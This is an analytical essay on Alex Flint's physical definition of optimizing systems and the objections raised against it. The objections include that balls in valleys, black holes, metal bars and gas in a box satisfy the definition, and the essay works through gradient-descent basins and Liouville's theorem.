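# Alex Flint's definition of optimization and the objection that trivial physical systems satisfy it

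## What Flint's definition says and what it was meant to fix

In engineering and computer science, optimizing means looking for the value that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. People who study the risks of advanced AI use the word more loosely, for anything that pushes the world towards particular outcomes, and they have long wanted a definition that includes programs and people but excludes rocks. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization*, posted in June 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, proposes one based on physical behaviour. It defines an optimizing system as a whole system that moves from many different starting states to a few end states, and keeps doing so when something knocks it off course. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also behaves this way, and much of the argument over the definition is about whether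 that is a fault.

### The problem Flint inherited

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) had already proposed a way to measure optimization. It ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the fraction that rank at least as high as the actual outcome. A small fraction means that luck would rarely have done as well, and the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal is the optimization power in bits. For example, if a room has 1,024 equally likely arrangements and its owner likes only seven others at least as much as the one she gets, the fraction is 8/1,024, or 1/128, and the optimization power is 7 bits.

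The number requires an agent whose preferences supply the ranking, so Yudkowsky also restricts when we can talk about optimization. Describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the overall description of events, and there must be no better description that leaves optimization out. If a coin always lands heads, for example, "it always lands heads" is enough, and we don't need to add that the coin wants to. He also says that talking about optimization is useful when an observer who disturbs a system can no longer predict its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. This is very close to Flint's idea, except that Flint treats it as a property of the system, while Yudkowsky treats it as a matter of what the observer knows.

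Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) criticizes a family of definitions in which he includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap therefore seems to optimize the amount of water in the bottle, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. Filan, who credits the example largely to the researcher Abram Demski, thinks this is plainly wrong. The cap is a rigid object, and any optimizing happened earlier, when somebody designed it.

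The bottle cap is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's definition than its fame suggests, as Filan admits in the same post. "A rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "an optimizer", so Yudkowsky's own restriction already excludes it. Filan was uneasy about relying on that restriction, because he thought a system should still count as an optimizer if it falls short of the best in complicated ways that are all predictable from its source code. He therefore added the case of a human liver and its owner's bank balance, where no such simple description is available. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he argued that the same definitions also exclude real optimizers. This could happen when a backup would produce the same result if the optimizer were removed.

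Filan wanted a test that a person could apply to source code without running it, since a trained AI system might contain an optimizer that its builders never intended. He expected a good definition to refer to the internal details of the algorithm. Flint instead defined optimization by how a whole system behaves, so his proposal can rule out the bottle cap as an optimizer without being the test Filan wanted.

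### The conditions

Flint declines to begin by dividing the world into an agent and the thing it works on. He takes a physically closed system that contains both. One of his examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. The configuration space is the set of all states that the system counts as being able to occupy, which here means every arrangement of the people and the materials. Two sets inside that space matter:

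- The basin of attraction is the set of configurations from which the system tends towards its target. For the builders, it holds the arrangements in which they are alive and the materials are usable.
- The target set is the set of configurations towards which the system tends, here those in which a house matching the blueprint stands.

The target set has to be smaller than the basin. It is less clear how much smaller, because Flint sometimes writes "small", sometimes only implies "smaller", and gives no threshold. The system must also tend to move into the target set from any configuration in the basin under the ordinary laws of physics.

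The last condition concerns perturbations, meaning changes made to the configuration while the system is running. The system has to keep tending towards the same target set after a perturbation, though it may end at a different member of it. For example, if somebody takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning. The system doesn't have to withstand every perturbation, such as one that scrambles the atoms in the chamber so thoroughly that no builders are left.

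Flint notes that these ideas are close to dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change over time, where his target set is called an attractor. A review posted under the essay argues that the condition about perturbations is redundant, because the basin consists of exactly those states that lead to the target, so a push that leaves the system inside its basin cannot stop it from getting there. The argument is logically correct, at least for pushes that only move the system to another point in its configuration space, since a displaced system is just a system with a new starting point. The condition is still useful in practice because it makes anyone applying the definition specify which disturbances they mean.

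*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) formalizes the idea and treats disturbances in this way. It works in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A pattern of live cells is robust for some property, within a set of surroundings, if the grid eventually reaches a state with that property whichever of those surroundings the pattern starts in. A disturbance partway through the run is then part of the starting surroundings. For example, if a glider (a small pattern that travels across the grid) hits the pattern at step fifty, it was already on the grid and on course to hit it at the start.

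Flint also proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems with one another.

Robustness is how many kinds of perturbation, and how large, a system can withstand and still reach its target set. Flint's example is a self-driving car crossing a city. The car still reaches its destination if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but it may not if someone alters the memory that holds critical parts of its code.

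Duality is how far a system can be split into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot that carries a vase around a room splits easily into the robot, which optimizes, and the vase, which is optimized. Such systems often recover well from interference with the part being optimized but badly from interference with the part that optimizes.

A system is retargetable if a very small change can give it a different target set and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells in the robot will make it carry the vase to another corner, but a microscopic change to a ball in a valley generally won't make it roll somewhere else. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* treats duality and retargetability as hard to tell apart and formalizes only retargetability.

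Flint's definition requires an optimizing system to have some robustness, but not duality (a separate engine) or retargetability (a goal that somebody could swap for another). Anyone who feels that a real optimizer must have either of these is using a stricter standard than Flint's.

### The square root of two, worked through

Flint's first example is a few lines of code that compute the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly steps downhill on a function. The function is (x² − 2)², which equals zero at √2 ≈ 1.41421 and at −√2 and is positive everywhere else. Its gradient, or slope, is 4x(x² − 2). On each pass the program subtracts 0.001 times the gradient from its current estimate x, so that

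new x = x − 0.004x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

It stops once the gradient is smaller in size than 10⁻⁸.

From x = 1 the gradient is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the one after that is about 1.008. Close to the root each pass removes 1.6% of the remaining error, and the whole run takes roughly 1,300 passes. Suppose somebody opens a debugger in the middle of the run and overwrites x with 3. The gradient there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, then about 2.840. The program takes longer to finish but still converges to the same root. Flint points out that this is unusual, since overwriting a variable in most running software either does nothing or ruins the result.

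Flint slightly overstates what the program can do. He allows any number as the first guess and takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, but the formula above gives a different basin.

| Starting value of x | Where the program ends |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stops at once and returns 0, because the gradient there is zero |
| Between 0 and about 15.9 | √2 |
| Between about −15.9 and 0 | −√2 |
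| Between about 15.9 and 22.4 in size | Changes sign at least once, then settles at one root or the other |
| Beyond about 22.4 in size | Never settles; the estimate grows without limit |

The factor in brackets, 1.008 − 0.004x², explains all of this. It is positive when x² is below 252, which puts the first edge at √252 ≈ 15.87. Any starting value between 0 and that edge leads to a next value between 0 and 6.16, and from there the estimate moves steadily to √2. Past the edge, a step overshoots zero. Starting at 16, the estimate jumps to −0.256 and ends at −√2. Starting at 22, it jumps to about −20.4, then to 13.5, and ends at √2. Once x² passes 502, at x ≈ 22.4, the factor drops below −1 and every step moves the estimate farther from zero, so 23 becomes −25.5, then 40.5.

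Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin has a finite extent, and the example can be repaired by either shrinking the basin or including both roots in the target set. But he names √2 as the only target, and an overwrite to −1 prevents the system from reaching it, even if that change looks harmless compared with an overwrite to 3.

The edges of the basin also depend on the step size. With a step of 0.1 instead of 0.001, a start at 1 still converges, but an overwrite to 3 sends the estimate to −5.4, then to about 53, and it keeps diverging. Later in the essay, Flint assumes a convex function, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, and says that gradient descent will then certainly reach the optimum. That too requires a small enough step. On x², for example, any step larger than 1 diverges. With more variables, the edge of the basin can be far more complicated. *Gradient Descent with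 Large Step Sizes* (2025) examines matrix factorization, the task of finding matrices whose product is a given matrix. Near the largest step size that still converges, the region of successful starts has a fractal boundary with an estimated dimension of 1.249, and starting points arbitrarily close together can end at very different solutions.

### What the definition leaves out, and what it lets in

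For the bottle cap, Flint takes the system to be the bottle, the cap and the water. The basin and the target set both consist of the configurations in which the water is inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and the system merely stays where it is. The system also doesn't recover from perturbations, since a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint regards these as the same reason the bottle is not an optimizing system, because if stray molecules did return, the basin would be larger than the target set.

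Flint's case for excluding the billiard table is weaker. Rolling balls eventually come to rest, and moving one while they roll changes their final arrangement, so Flint concludes that the table has no target set towards which it moves despite perturbations. This is true of any particular arrangement, but the table does move towards the set of all arrangements in which every ball is at rest, because friction stops the balls from any start, even if one is moved. That set is tiny if a configuration includes the balls' speeds. Flint does count speed when he discusses a ball in a valley, and he allows a tree to finish in any of many shapes. The billiard table is excluded only if "everything at rest" does not count as a target, and the definition gives no rule for leaving that target out.

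Flint does count a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, and he gives the example its own section. The ball can start anywhere in the valley and will still reach the target, the bottom, if its position or velocity is changed along the way, but not if it is turned into a cube. He considers it a weak optimizing system, weaker than the same valley with a robot that helps the ball along. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* draws the same distinction. Its analog of the bottle cap is a block, which sits still until something disturbs it and does not count as an optimizing system. Its analog of the ball is an eater, which does count because it swallows oncoming gliders and returns to its original shape. Critics who objected that a rolling ball satisfies the definition were raising a case that Flint had already included.

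## Balls, black holes and other simple attractors

Many simple systems, like the ball in a valley, settle into an attractor that is smaller than its basin, and so meet Flint's definition. Water runs to the lowest point of a sink, and a swinging pendulum comes to rest. Few people would say that these systems optimize anything, so Flint must either admit that his definition is too broad or insist that they do optimize, in which case "optimization" means much less than people who use the word tend to assume. The second choice is awkward for anyone who argues that an advanced AI would be dangerous because it would be a powerful optimizer, since draining water would also count as optimization and the danger would have to come from something else.

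Flint made the second choice, and stuck to it as commenters brought him stranger cases.

### Black holes, planets and a puddle

In the comments under *The ground of optimization*, Richard Ngo asked whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy turns the galaxy into a system that optimizes for having a really big black hole in the middle. He credited the example to Ramana Kumar. Flint replied on 27 June 2020 that it does, and that a large planet placed near several smaller ones would also qualify if the smaller planets eventually collapse into it. He compared both cases to a ball rolling down a hill. Another commenter went further, writing that although it is odd to think of a black hole as an agent, physics can feel like one more force competing to control the future.

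Flint may have conceded more than he needed to. A black hole pulls on a distant star no harder than any other object of the same mass would, and a star that circles it at a safe distance keeps circling. Flint's essay had already excluded a satellite in orbit because a pushed satellite moves to a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. The same is true of most of a galaxy. The black hole attracts, in Flint's sense, only matter that is already losing energy and spiralling inwards, such as gas slowed by friction. This makes the basin of attraction smaller but doesn't remove the objection, because gas spiralling into a black hole is still a system with an attractor and doesn't look like an optimizer.

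The objection also applies to the satellite. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted in the same thread, pointed out that thin air gradually slows a satellite down. If the target is burnt wreckage on the Earth's surface, the satellite is an optimizing system in the same way as the ball.

A commenter called Chantiel misunderstood Flint's reference to a bottle cap, picturing an open cap with water in it, and argued that it tends to dry out from a wide range of starting states. Flint explained that he had meant a cap on a bottle, but he accepted a version of the example. He wrote that a container engineered to evaporate water poured anywhere into it, and to condense the water in a central area, would be an optimizing system, though with nothing resembling agency. It makes no difference that someone designed this container and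 no one designed the black hole, because Flint's definition considers only how a system behaves from now on. Flint also could not exclude cases like the drying cap merely because they increase entropy (roughly, disorder), since humans and robots do the same to their surroundings by giving off heat.

Flint conceded to Ngo that, because of cases like the black hole, his definition "isn't yet a very good definition of what agency is", or of whatever concept should replace agency. He did not say that it was a bad definition of optimization. His essay had already treated agents as a subset of optimizing systems, giving a tree as an example of a system that optimizes without being an agent.

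Flint's remark about a replacement does create a problem for him, though, because the essay recommends asking whether a whole system is an optimizing system instead of asking which object is the optimizer. If black holes count as optimizing systems, anyone who follows this advice needs another way to pick out the systems worth worrying about. Flint pointed Ngo to a proposal by Rohin Shah, another commenter, based on the range of tasks that an object can accomplish.

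### Does it help that optimization comes in degrees?

Flint's main defence is that there is no sharp line between systems that optimize and systems that don't. The ball counts as a weak optimizing system because it withstands only a few kinds of perturbation, and only within limits. Ignoring friction and spin, a ball kicked at about 14 metres per second from the bottom of a ten-metre-deep valley will go over the rim. If we build a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there.

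Flint then adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system withstands more disturbances and optimizes more strongly. He imagines a sequence of systems between the ball alone and the ball with the robot. The robot also makes the system vulnerable in new ways, because someone can damage it or alter its code.

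| Change to the system | Ball alone | Ball with robot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the ball within the valley | It reaches the bottom | It reaches the bottom |
| Someone builds a barrier across the slope | It stops at the barrier | The robot lifts it over |
| Someone turns the ball into a cube | It stops rolling | A capable robot could carry it down |
| Someone cuts the robot's wires | Does not apply | The ball still rolls down, unless something blocks it |
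| Someone flips a sign in the robot's code | Does not apply | The robot carries the ball to the highest point |

Flint treats the last two changes as new weaknesses of the system, but the flipped sign is more serious than the dead robot. If the robot is dead, gravity still pulls the ball down, as it did before the robot was added, so the system loses only the extra robustness. A robot with the flipped sign is worse than no robot, because it works against gravity.

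Whether the robot makes the system more robust therefore depends on how we measure robustness. The robot lets the system withstand more kinds of perturbation, but it also lets a smaller change defeat the system. One flipped bit may be enough to make the robot work against its task, while hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling. Flint himself says that the system with the robot has more microscopic ways to fail. His measure covers both the variety and the size of perturbations, but he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

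Ngo thought this was a deep problem. Flicking a switch is a tiny perturbation, but it can turn a highly optimizing AI into a system that does nothing. Ngo argued that we can't say which perturbations are small in any interesting way unless we already know which part of the system is doing the optimizing, and Flint had set out to avoid relying on that knowledge. Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning towards a goal using abstractions. That would exclude the ball but also evolution, and he expected that the definition would have to be broadened to include evolution.

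Flint gives the ball and the ball with the robot the same basin, which is every place in the valley where the ball might start. But if a system withstands exactly those perturbations that leave it inside its basin, two systems with the same basin and the same target are equally robust. The system with the robot counts as more robust only if the configuration space also includes arrangements of barriers, and someone has to decide which barriers to include before comparing the two systems.

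The black hole is the hardest case for this defence, because it ranks near the strong end of a scale that was supposed to put trivial systems at the weak end. Flint told Ngo that a black hole doesn't respond in any meaningful way to hurdles, which is true if responding means trying something different. But his measure of robustness counts only whether the system still reaches its target. A barrier in the way of a black hole falls in and makes it heavier. A loose wire can stop a robot, but very little that anyone could do would stop nearby gas from falling into a black hole.

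Flint offered a different scale later in the exchange, when Ngo described a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens. Flint agreed that this should not count as optimization, and suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. For the rock the two are the same size, so the degree is zero. The measure does not solve the problem of the ball, however. The bottom of a valley is a small target however wide the valley is, so a ball in a wider valley would count as a stronger optimizer even though its behavior is no more sophisticated.

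Abram Demski has a more general doubt about robustness, which appears in *All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*, a forum page that collects the exchanges of Alex Altair, who runs a research group called Dovetail. Flint's definition depends on perturbations that may never happen, and Demski is suspicious of using them to reason about real systems. For example, in a valley without barriers, the ball rolls down while the robot watches, just as it would without the robot. The robot would make a difference only if somebody built a barrier. Relying on hypothetical perturbations need not be a fault, since a working smoke alarm differs from a broken one even in a house that never catches fire. But it means that a system's degree of optimization depends on which hypothetical events we think are worth considering.

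### How earlier writers dealt with the ball

One commenter was reminded of the 1950s, when people inspired by Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, tried to define purposeful behaviour as robust convergence to a goal state. This work goes back at least to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow. They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Only active behaviour can be purposeful. They were most interested in purposeful behaviour that involves feedback, as when a torpedo uses signals from its target to correct its course.

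On this scheme a ball rolling downhill is passive, so it has no purpose. But Flint can't easily use this answer, because it requires a boundary around the object. He treats the ball and the valley as one closed system, so the energy comes from inside the system.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel discussed a ball in a bowl in *Teleology Revisited* (1977). He held that a goal-directed system can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes, and that it compensates for disturbances. This is close to Flint's definition, and the ball satisfies it. Nagel therefore added a requirement that the variables which keep the system on course be independent of each other. Within limits, the laws of nature alone must allow any value of one to occur with any value of another. His example of a system that meets this requirement is the human body keeping the water content of the blood steady.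 The kidneys and the muscles both contribute, and the state of one does not by itself fix the state of the other. The ball fails the requirement because its distance from the bottom of the bowl fixes the force that pushes it back.

Nagel's requirement would exclude the black hole too, because masses and distances fix the pull of gravity. The robot would pass, since no law of nature ties the position of its arm to the position of a barrier. Flint's square-root program also seems to pass, because Flint insists on treating it as a physical computer. The program resembles the ball in that the current estimate fixes the size of the next correction, but the estimate and the correction occupy different memory cells. Physics allows those cells to hold any pair of numbers, and the code makes them match. So the requirement seems to keep the examples that Flint most wanted to include and remove the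 ones that were awkward for his definition.

Whether the ball meets Nagel's requirement depends on how we describe the ball, though. Force depends on displacement in the bowl, but position and velocity are independent, since a ball at any given spot could be moving at any speed in any direction. Someone who chose position and velocity as the variables could argue that the ball meets the requirement. Nagel's requirement needs a rule for choosing the relevant variables, much as Flint's definition needs a rule for choosing the relevant perturbations.

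### Leaving the ball in and treating agents separately

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the review that called Flint's condition about perturbations redundant. LessWrong gave her a $200 prize for it during its *2020 Review*, a retrospective on that year's posts. She says that without the condition, Flint's definition describes the standard attractor of dynamical systems theory. Flint had wondered whether the theory covers attractors that act along only some of a system's dimensions, as in the valley, and she answers that this is completely standard too. The essay's value therefore has to come from its applications, and she finds two of the main ones, both about AI, poorly justified.

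She thinks the definition leaves out learning, and she describes agency as optimization plus learning. An agent can steer any universe in a whole class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas an optimizing system only has to do this in one universe.

Learning does separate the ball from an agent. A ball dropped into a valley always follows the local slope, which takes it to a low point whatever the valley's shape, without any information in advance. In a sense, then, it succeeds in many unknown environments. But if a ridge lies between the ball and the lowest point, the ball will get stuck behind the ridge however often we repeat the experiment. Something that learned could use the first failure to do better on the second attempt.

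Kosoy's concern is practical. She writes that bacteria optimize for infection and runaway global warming optimizes for higher temperatures. A bubble of false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads outwards, would optimize too. If the study of AI risk were the study of dangerous optimization, it would have to cover all of these, although they need very different solutions. This is a more useful form of the original objection. Kosoy doesn't deny that such things optimize, but she objects to starting from a category that includes them when thinking about AI.

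She also asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, since Flint's own example was a tree. The square-root program might qualify if it counts as AI, but the researcher at the Applied Physics Laboratory doubted that it does, and asked whether it and ordinary thermostats would count as AI systems under Flint's scheme. Neither is dangerous, so they don't help Flint show that the middle category matters for safety. Kosoy agrees that a system can be dangerous without having been designed as an agent, but she thinks this is because agency can arise in it anyway.

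Dovetail draws a different lesson from the same cases. Its *Defining optimization* discusses attractors under the heading of boring optimization. It notes that most attempts at a definition will include them, although people care about optimization because it seems unusual, surprising or impressive, and very simple systems with attractors are not. Dovetail accepts them as optimizers but says that agents are the more interesting class. Its *Optimization* makes the same distinction, arguing that agents seem especially dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to bring about changes. The distinction depends mostly on the word "trying", which Dovetail itself puts in quotation marks.

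So Kosoy and Dovetail classify the ball in the same way, and disagree mainly about whether the larger class is worth studying first. Dovetail agrees with Flint that the ball counts as an optimizing system, but its account doesn't support using robustness to rank the ball below the robot. Dovetail defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states, whether or not it recovers from perturbations. It measures the strength of optimization by how far up the ordering the system gets and how long that takes. It uses robustness as a measure only if we can locate an optimizer in some part of the system.

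Altair defended the broad category in a discussion under Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023), which proposes that we see something as an agent when we would trust its judgement over our own. Altair replied that optimization is more general and involves no beliefs or reasoning. For example, Altair believes that some optimization process wears mountains down, and so predicts that they will erode despite knowing little about the chemistry of rocks. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about prediction, but Altair does not require that no simpler description be available. Altair readily accepts that any good abstraction allows this kind of prediction, which makes the category useful but also very large.

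Altair's answer is that agents, unlike balls and mountains, have a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome and which an agent needs when it chooses between actions with uncertain results. Matt MacDermott, another researcher, wasn't convinced that this excludes the ball. Suppose that a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. We could treat those frequencies as the ball's values for the holes. MacDermott recognized that it is somewhat circular to infer these values from the ball's behaviour and then measure how well the ball optimizes for them. The ball also doesn't use the values to make choices, whereas an agent could use them to decide whether to settle for the medium hole or gamble on reaching the large one.

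## Closed systems and the problem of measuring the target set

Flint's definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin of attraction, but it doesn't specify how to measure either. Two commenters under his essay reached opposite conclusions about closed systems. One asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer, since heat spreads through an unevenly heated bar until the temperature is uniform. This happens whatever the starting pattern, unless the bar is hot enough to vaporize. The commenter wrote that, by the same reasoning, practically any closed physical system trivially optimizes towards higher entropy. The other commenter, clwainwright, argued that no closed physical system can meet the definition, because entropy tends to increase and so the target set is never smaller than the basin.

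The metal-bar commenter and clwainwright disagree because they count states differently. A microstate fixes the position and motion of every particle, while a macrostate groups all the microstates that look the same at a coarser level, such as those with the same temperature at each point along the bar. The metal-bar commenter counts macrostates, and a uniform temperature is only one of a great many, whereas clwainwright counts microstates, almost all of which look uniform.

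### Why a closed system can't funnel its microstates

clwainwright's argument appeals to entropy, but a theorem from classical mechanics makes it exact. Phase space has an axis for every coordinate of every particle's position and momentum, so each microstate is a point in it and a set of possible starting microstates is a region with a volume. As the system runs, the region changes shape. Liouville's theorem says that its volume stays the same if no friction drains energy from the system. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, derives this by treating the points as a fluid that nothing creates or destroys.

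Suppose every microstate in the basin has moved into the target set by some later time. The volume they occupy hasn't changed, so the target set must be at least as large as the basin, but Flint requires it to be smaller. Allowing a few failures hardly helps. If 99% of the basin is in the target set at some moment, the target set must be at least 99% as large as the basin. If the target set were a millionth of the basin's size, at most one starting microstate in a million could be in it at any given moment.

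The ball in a valley seems to break this rule. Let x be the ball's distance from the bottom and v its velocity, and let friction slow it at a damping rate c:

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −cv − f(x)

Here f(x) is the pull of the slope. The growth rate of a small area in the (x, v) plane is the rate at which dx/dt changes with x, which is zero, plus the rate at which dv/dt changes with v, which is −c. The area therefore shrinks as exp(−ct), which agrees with Rothman's result for a damped pendulum. If c is 0.5 per second, less than 1% of the original area is left after ten seconds.

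Liouville's theorem still holds because x and v don't describe a closed system. Friction turns the ball's motion into heat, which is the motion of atoms in the air and valley floor, and those atoms move differently depending on where the ball started. If we include them, the total volume doesn't shrink. The same is true of Flint's square-root program. A computer that replaces a 3 in its memory with 1.41421 gives off heat, and the erased difference between starting values remains in the motion of the surrounding atoms. Flint asks for a closed system and a target set smaller than the basin, but no system can meet both conditions if we count every microstate.

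clwainwright's own example is a sealed box of dirt, air and fungal spores. A mushroom grows in it much as a seed grows into Flint's tree, but without any sunlight to complicate the accounting. The atoms can form a grown mushroom, together with the heat that it gives off, in vastly more ways than they can form dirt full of unused nutrients. Since the basin includes the target set, nearly all of the basin already consists of grown mushrooms.

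Flint calls the target set in his tree example tiny, but he compares it with every possible arrangement of the same atoms, most of which are diffuse gas. His definition requires comparing it with the basin, which contains only arrangements with a viable tree.

### A hundred molecules in a box

Suppose a box has two equal halves and holds 100 gas molecules, all of which start on the left. They soon spread out, and the number on the left then usually stays between 40 and 60. If that range is the target, it covers 21 of the 101 possible macrostates, where a macrostate is the number of molecules on the left. A microstate specifies which half each molecule is in, and the target covers about 96% of the 2¹⁰⁰ microstates. UCF's *Chapter 15 Thermodynamics*, part of an online textbook, gives the same percentage for 40 to 60 heads in 100 coin tosses.

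The two counts move further apart as the number of molecules grows:

| Molecules in the box | Target: number on the left | Share of macrostates | Share of microstates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 to 60 | 21% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 499,000 to 501,000 | 0.2% | 95% |

The larger box is a strong optimizing system by the first count, which has its possibilities narrowing to a five-hundredth of their former range, but by the second count they barely narrow at all. Liouville's theorem is compatible with both results because it limits only the count of microstates.

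With 100 molecules, the gas is also outside its target range about 4% of the time, and in principle all the molecules will eventually return to the left. For coins, UCF estimates that getting 100 heads or 100 tails would take a trillion times the age of the universe if all the coins were tossed once per second. Flint requires only a tendency to move towards the target, so these rare exceptions probably don't disqualify the gas.

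If we measure the target set by counting macrostates, the builders, the tree and the square-root program satisfy Flint's definition, because a finished house is a small target when we ignore the heat that the builders give off. But the gas and the metal bar satisfy it too. Counting microstates instead excludes the gas and the bar, along with everything that Flint wanted to include.

The commenter who raised the metal bar example liked the definition and wanted to add a measure of how interesting an optimization is. Robustness wouldn't work as that measure, because the bar and the black hole are both harder to disrupt than an AI. The commenter's practical worry was that a program might incidentally keep some simple quantity steady, such as the average size of a neural network's weights. This would count as optimization under the definition, and people would still have to decide whether it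 was worrying or trivial.

### Is the universe an optimizing system?

Flint considers entropy in his essay when he asks whether the whole universe is an optimizing system. He takes the basin to be every possible configuration of matter and energy, and the target set to be the configurations of maximum entropy. Almost all configurations are at or near maximum entropy, so the target set fills almost the whole basin. Flint concludes that the universe is either not an optimizing system or an extremely weak one.

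The metal-bar commenter thought this verdict mixed the two ways of counting. If we count macrostates, the target may be a single state, a very thin bath of particles at a uniform temperature, and the universe is then an extremely powerful optimizer that takes almost forever to finish. If we count microstates, the commenter saw no reason to leave the low-entropy ones out of the target, because each is as likely as any other and no force pushes the universe out of them. The target set would then equal the basin, and the universe wouldn't be optimizing even weakly.

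The researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected for a different reason. She thought a system that gets nearly everything in its basin into its target was a strong optimizer, and she saw no value in a rule comparing the sizes of the two sets. Her proposal avoids the counting problem, but it also removes Flint's main reason for calling the universe a weak optimizer.

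Flint excludes the universe because its target set fills most of its basin, but this is equally true of examples he favours, such as clwainwright's mushroom. To include the mushroom and exclude the universe, he would have to count macrostates for the mushroom and microstates for the universe.

Flint also admits that any system sealed in a chamber will eventually run out of power and decay into a uniform gas, so in a sense there are no optimizing systems. He doesn't consider this serious, since engineers say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without mentioning the heat death of the universe. He suggests either assuming that each system has an external power source or requiring it to move towards its target only up to some time T.

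The time limit deals with eventual decay but doesn't answer clwainwright's objection, because Liouville's theorem also holds before T. It doesn't exclude the metal bar either, since a small bar can reach a uniform temperature in minutes. An external power source is more promising if waste heat can also leave. The builders' chamber could then lose entropy to its surroundings, and its set of possible microstates could shrink. But the chamber would no longer be closed, and Flint would need to say which flows across its boundary he allows. He doesn't appear to have replied to clwainwright or to the metal-bar commenter.

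### Creating an optimizer by redescribing a system

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, showed that even without entropy, the size of the basin depends on how the system is described. Adding dummy variables that reset to zero after each step enlarges the basin of any system. Twenty dummy bits can start in 2²⁰ combinations, so they make the basin 1,048,576 times larger. The target set stays the same size because the bits are always zero there. By the measure that Flint suggested to Ngo, the size of the target set relative to the basin, the system becomes about a million times better at optimizing, although the only new thing it does is reset bits that nobody cares about.

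Flint could answer that a configuration must be a physical state, so nobody can add variables on paper. That answer doesn't apply to Gleave's second example, in which a program repeatedly overwrites a register (a memory cell) with zero, because this is a real physical process. The program reduces 256 possible values to one in an 8-bit register and about 18 billion billion to one in a 64-bit register, but clearing the larger register is hardly more difficult in the ordinary sense.

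Gleave considered choosing the configuration space by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler descriptions, but thought the result would still depend on the observer's prior assumptions. Ideally, any two observers would agree on a system's optimizing power to within a constant factor, though Gleave suspected this might be impossible. Another idea, for the register, was to consider how many other optimizing systems would have the same target set. Flint doesn't appear to have replied to Gleave either.

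The Applied Physics Laboratory researcher found that the choice of basin matters too. She imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out, so that all the molecules in the room eventually end up in the bottle. This is not an optimizing system if the basin contains only states with all the water already inside, as Flint defines it for an ordinary bottle, but it is one if the basin also includes states with water outside. She suggested always choosing a basin larger than the target and then judging the system by its behaviour. That works for her comparison, because a bottle with an ordinary cap does not qualify even with the larger basin. However, her special cap would need a power supply and somewhere to put waste heat, since a passive one would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

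Her other examples concern the distinction between a system and its perturbations. Flint's billiard balls come to rest because of friction. On a frictionless table with perfectly elastic collisions, they would keep bouncing until they fell into the pockets, though she allowed that a robot might have to nudge any that got stuck in a repeating pattern. She therefore proposed treating "all balls in the pockets" as the target and friction as a perturbation that may prevent the balls from reaching it. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a target, so the table could count as one even if it never reached its target.

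She treated the satellite in the same way. If the target is wreckage on the ground, air resistance is part of the optimizing system and a thruster that corrects the orbit is a perturbation. If the target is a particular orbit, the roles are reversed.

Flint is inconsistent about the satellite. He first denies that it is an optimizing system, then gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating loop of states that he identifies with a target set. His denial is right for a satellite without thrusters or air resistance, because a limit cycle of the kind he means has to draw in nearby states, and Liouville's theorem rules that out for a frictionless orbit. A satellite whose thrusters restore its orbit could have such a limit cycle.

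### Replacing the target set with a ranking

Richard Ngo questioned whether the definition needs a target set. Flint hadn't said what it means to move towards one. Either the system must reach the set, or we need a way to tell which configurations are closer to it. Ngo saw little point in dividing configurations into targets and non-targets if we have to rank them all anyway. He proposed using a utility function, which gives every configuration a score, and asking whether the score tends to rise despite perturbations. His example was a person who wants to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed she reaches, she tries to go faster, so no set of states is her target.

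Flint agreed that target sets can't describe a system that keeps moving in one direction with no endpoint. He had already noted this problem in his essay, using the example of a person trying to make money, since a bank balance has no upper limit. But he worried that if the definition used a ranking instead, every system would satisfy it, because we can always invent a ranking that a given system moves up. We could require that the ranking have a short description, or that it explain the system more briefly than any rival account, but he found this "quite dicey". He wanted to keep the idea of a system that returns to its course after being disturbed.

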